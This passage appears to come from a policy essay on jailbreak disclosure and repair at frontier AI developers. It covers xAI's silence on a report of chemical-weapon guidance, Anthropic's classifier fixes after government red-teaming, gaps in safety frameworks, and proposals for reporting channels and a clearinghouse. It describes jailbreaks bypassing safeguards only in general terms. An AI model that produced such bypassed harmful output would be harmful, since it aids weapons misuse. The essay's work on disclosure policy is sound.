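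xAI's response was worse. Rich Barton-Cooper of MATS sent the report to the company's address for reporting problems with its models. He included screenshots of extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He writes in the AI Frontiers essay that by August 2026 he had received only the automated reply. xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him, but if so, it missed the chance to have him check the fix.

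According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, government red teams found several weaknesses in the company's classifiers in an earlier exercise. Anthropic patched some of them, but one universal jailbreak led it to rethink the design. An average repair time would hide the difference between patches and larger repairs, so developers should also report their slowest repairs.

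### What developers promise to do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each has a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk.

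The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the core components of these frameworks: identifying the main risks, setting capability thresholds, testing whether a model has reached them, and adding safeguards if it has. The list does not include a deadline for repairing a safeguard or a duty to withdraw the model if the repair fails.

Some companies have gone further on continued testing. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes red-teaming and bounties after release, and OpenAI now runs a standing bounty for biology jailbreaks. In its *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*, Google DeepMind promises to review the framework periodically, which is different from retesting a deployed model's safeguards.

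Commitments about response time are vaguer. In its 2025 report, Anthropic gave its responsible scaling officer 30 days to investigate and act, which is the closest any commitment comes to a deadline. For Fable 5, the company promised to act quickly but didn't specify a timeframe.

In June, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers withdraw a model on their own initiative when the estimate of misuse risk exceeds a threshold, but Anthropic's position does not commit it to doing so.

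None of these commitments includes publishing a running estimate of misuse risk. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's series of risk reports, which rate risks in words. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, a separate risk from misuse, from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Readers cannot tell from these ratings how much the risk grew, or how much further it would have to grow before Anthropic restricted a model.

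GovAI made seven recommendations in 2026 that would fill some of these gaps for biological misuse. Developers would report how well their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, how easily users can bypass them, and how capable the model is after a bypass. They would also explain how the requirements tighten as models become more helpful to attackers, and how they reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge.

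Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 repair, though it concerns hacking, shows what such a report might contain. It describes the finding, the comparison with other models, the new classifier and its success against the reported technique. It omits the date the classifier was ready, the increase in false alarms and the effort needed to get past the new version. With those three details, an outsider could calculate the repair delay and begin to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

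### Safer ways to report a jailbreak

Developers can't start fixing a jailbreak until they know about it. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI argue in the AI Frontiers essay that most companies make reporting unnecessarily hard. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google directs users to feedback buttons in its products, which let them flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it.

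Anthropic handles jailbreak reports differently for the two main kinds of danger. Its bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks requires a confidentiality agreement that covers even repaired flaws. The cybersecurity jailbreak channel it opened after the June order has no such agreement. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, tell other affected companies and publish the findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had intervened over hacking but not biology.

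Companies may also have a legal reason to ignore reports. If a developer records a danger and fails to fix it in time, victims could later use that record to argue negligence. This may partly explain why some developers did not respond, but there is no direct evidence that it explains xAI's silence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four immediate changes. Confidentiality agreements should protect prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. The agreements should also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. Companies should publish their grading criteria, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. Year-round reporting channels should cover more kinds of harm, and companies should regularly share data on jailbreaks and repairs.

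In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and arrange publication. The CERT Coordination Center has done something similar for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several American universities released a tool that sends reports about AI systems into its process. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a way to share information about threats, but xAI is not a member. A clearinghouse could reach companies outside the forum if they chose to respond.

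Barton-Cooper and Gleave do outside testing themselves, so they have an interest in better terms for outside testers. But the clearinghouse they propose would give developers and the public information they now lack, by publishing how many jailbreaks people report for each model, how serious they are and how long repairs take. Repair time is one of the two delays that determine whether a developer can respond before risk crosses its threshold. Companies could release it without helping anyone repeat an attack.
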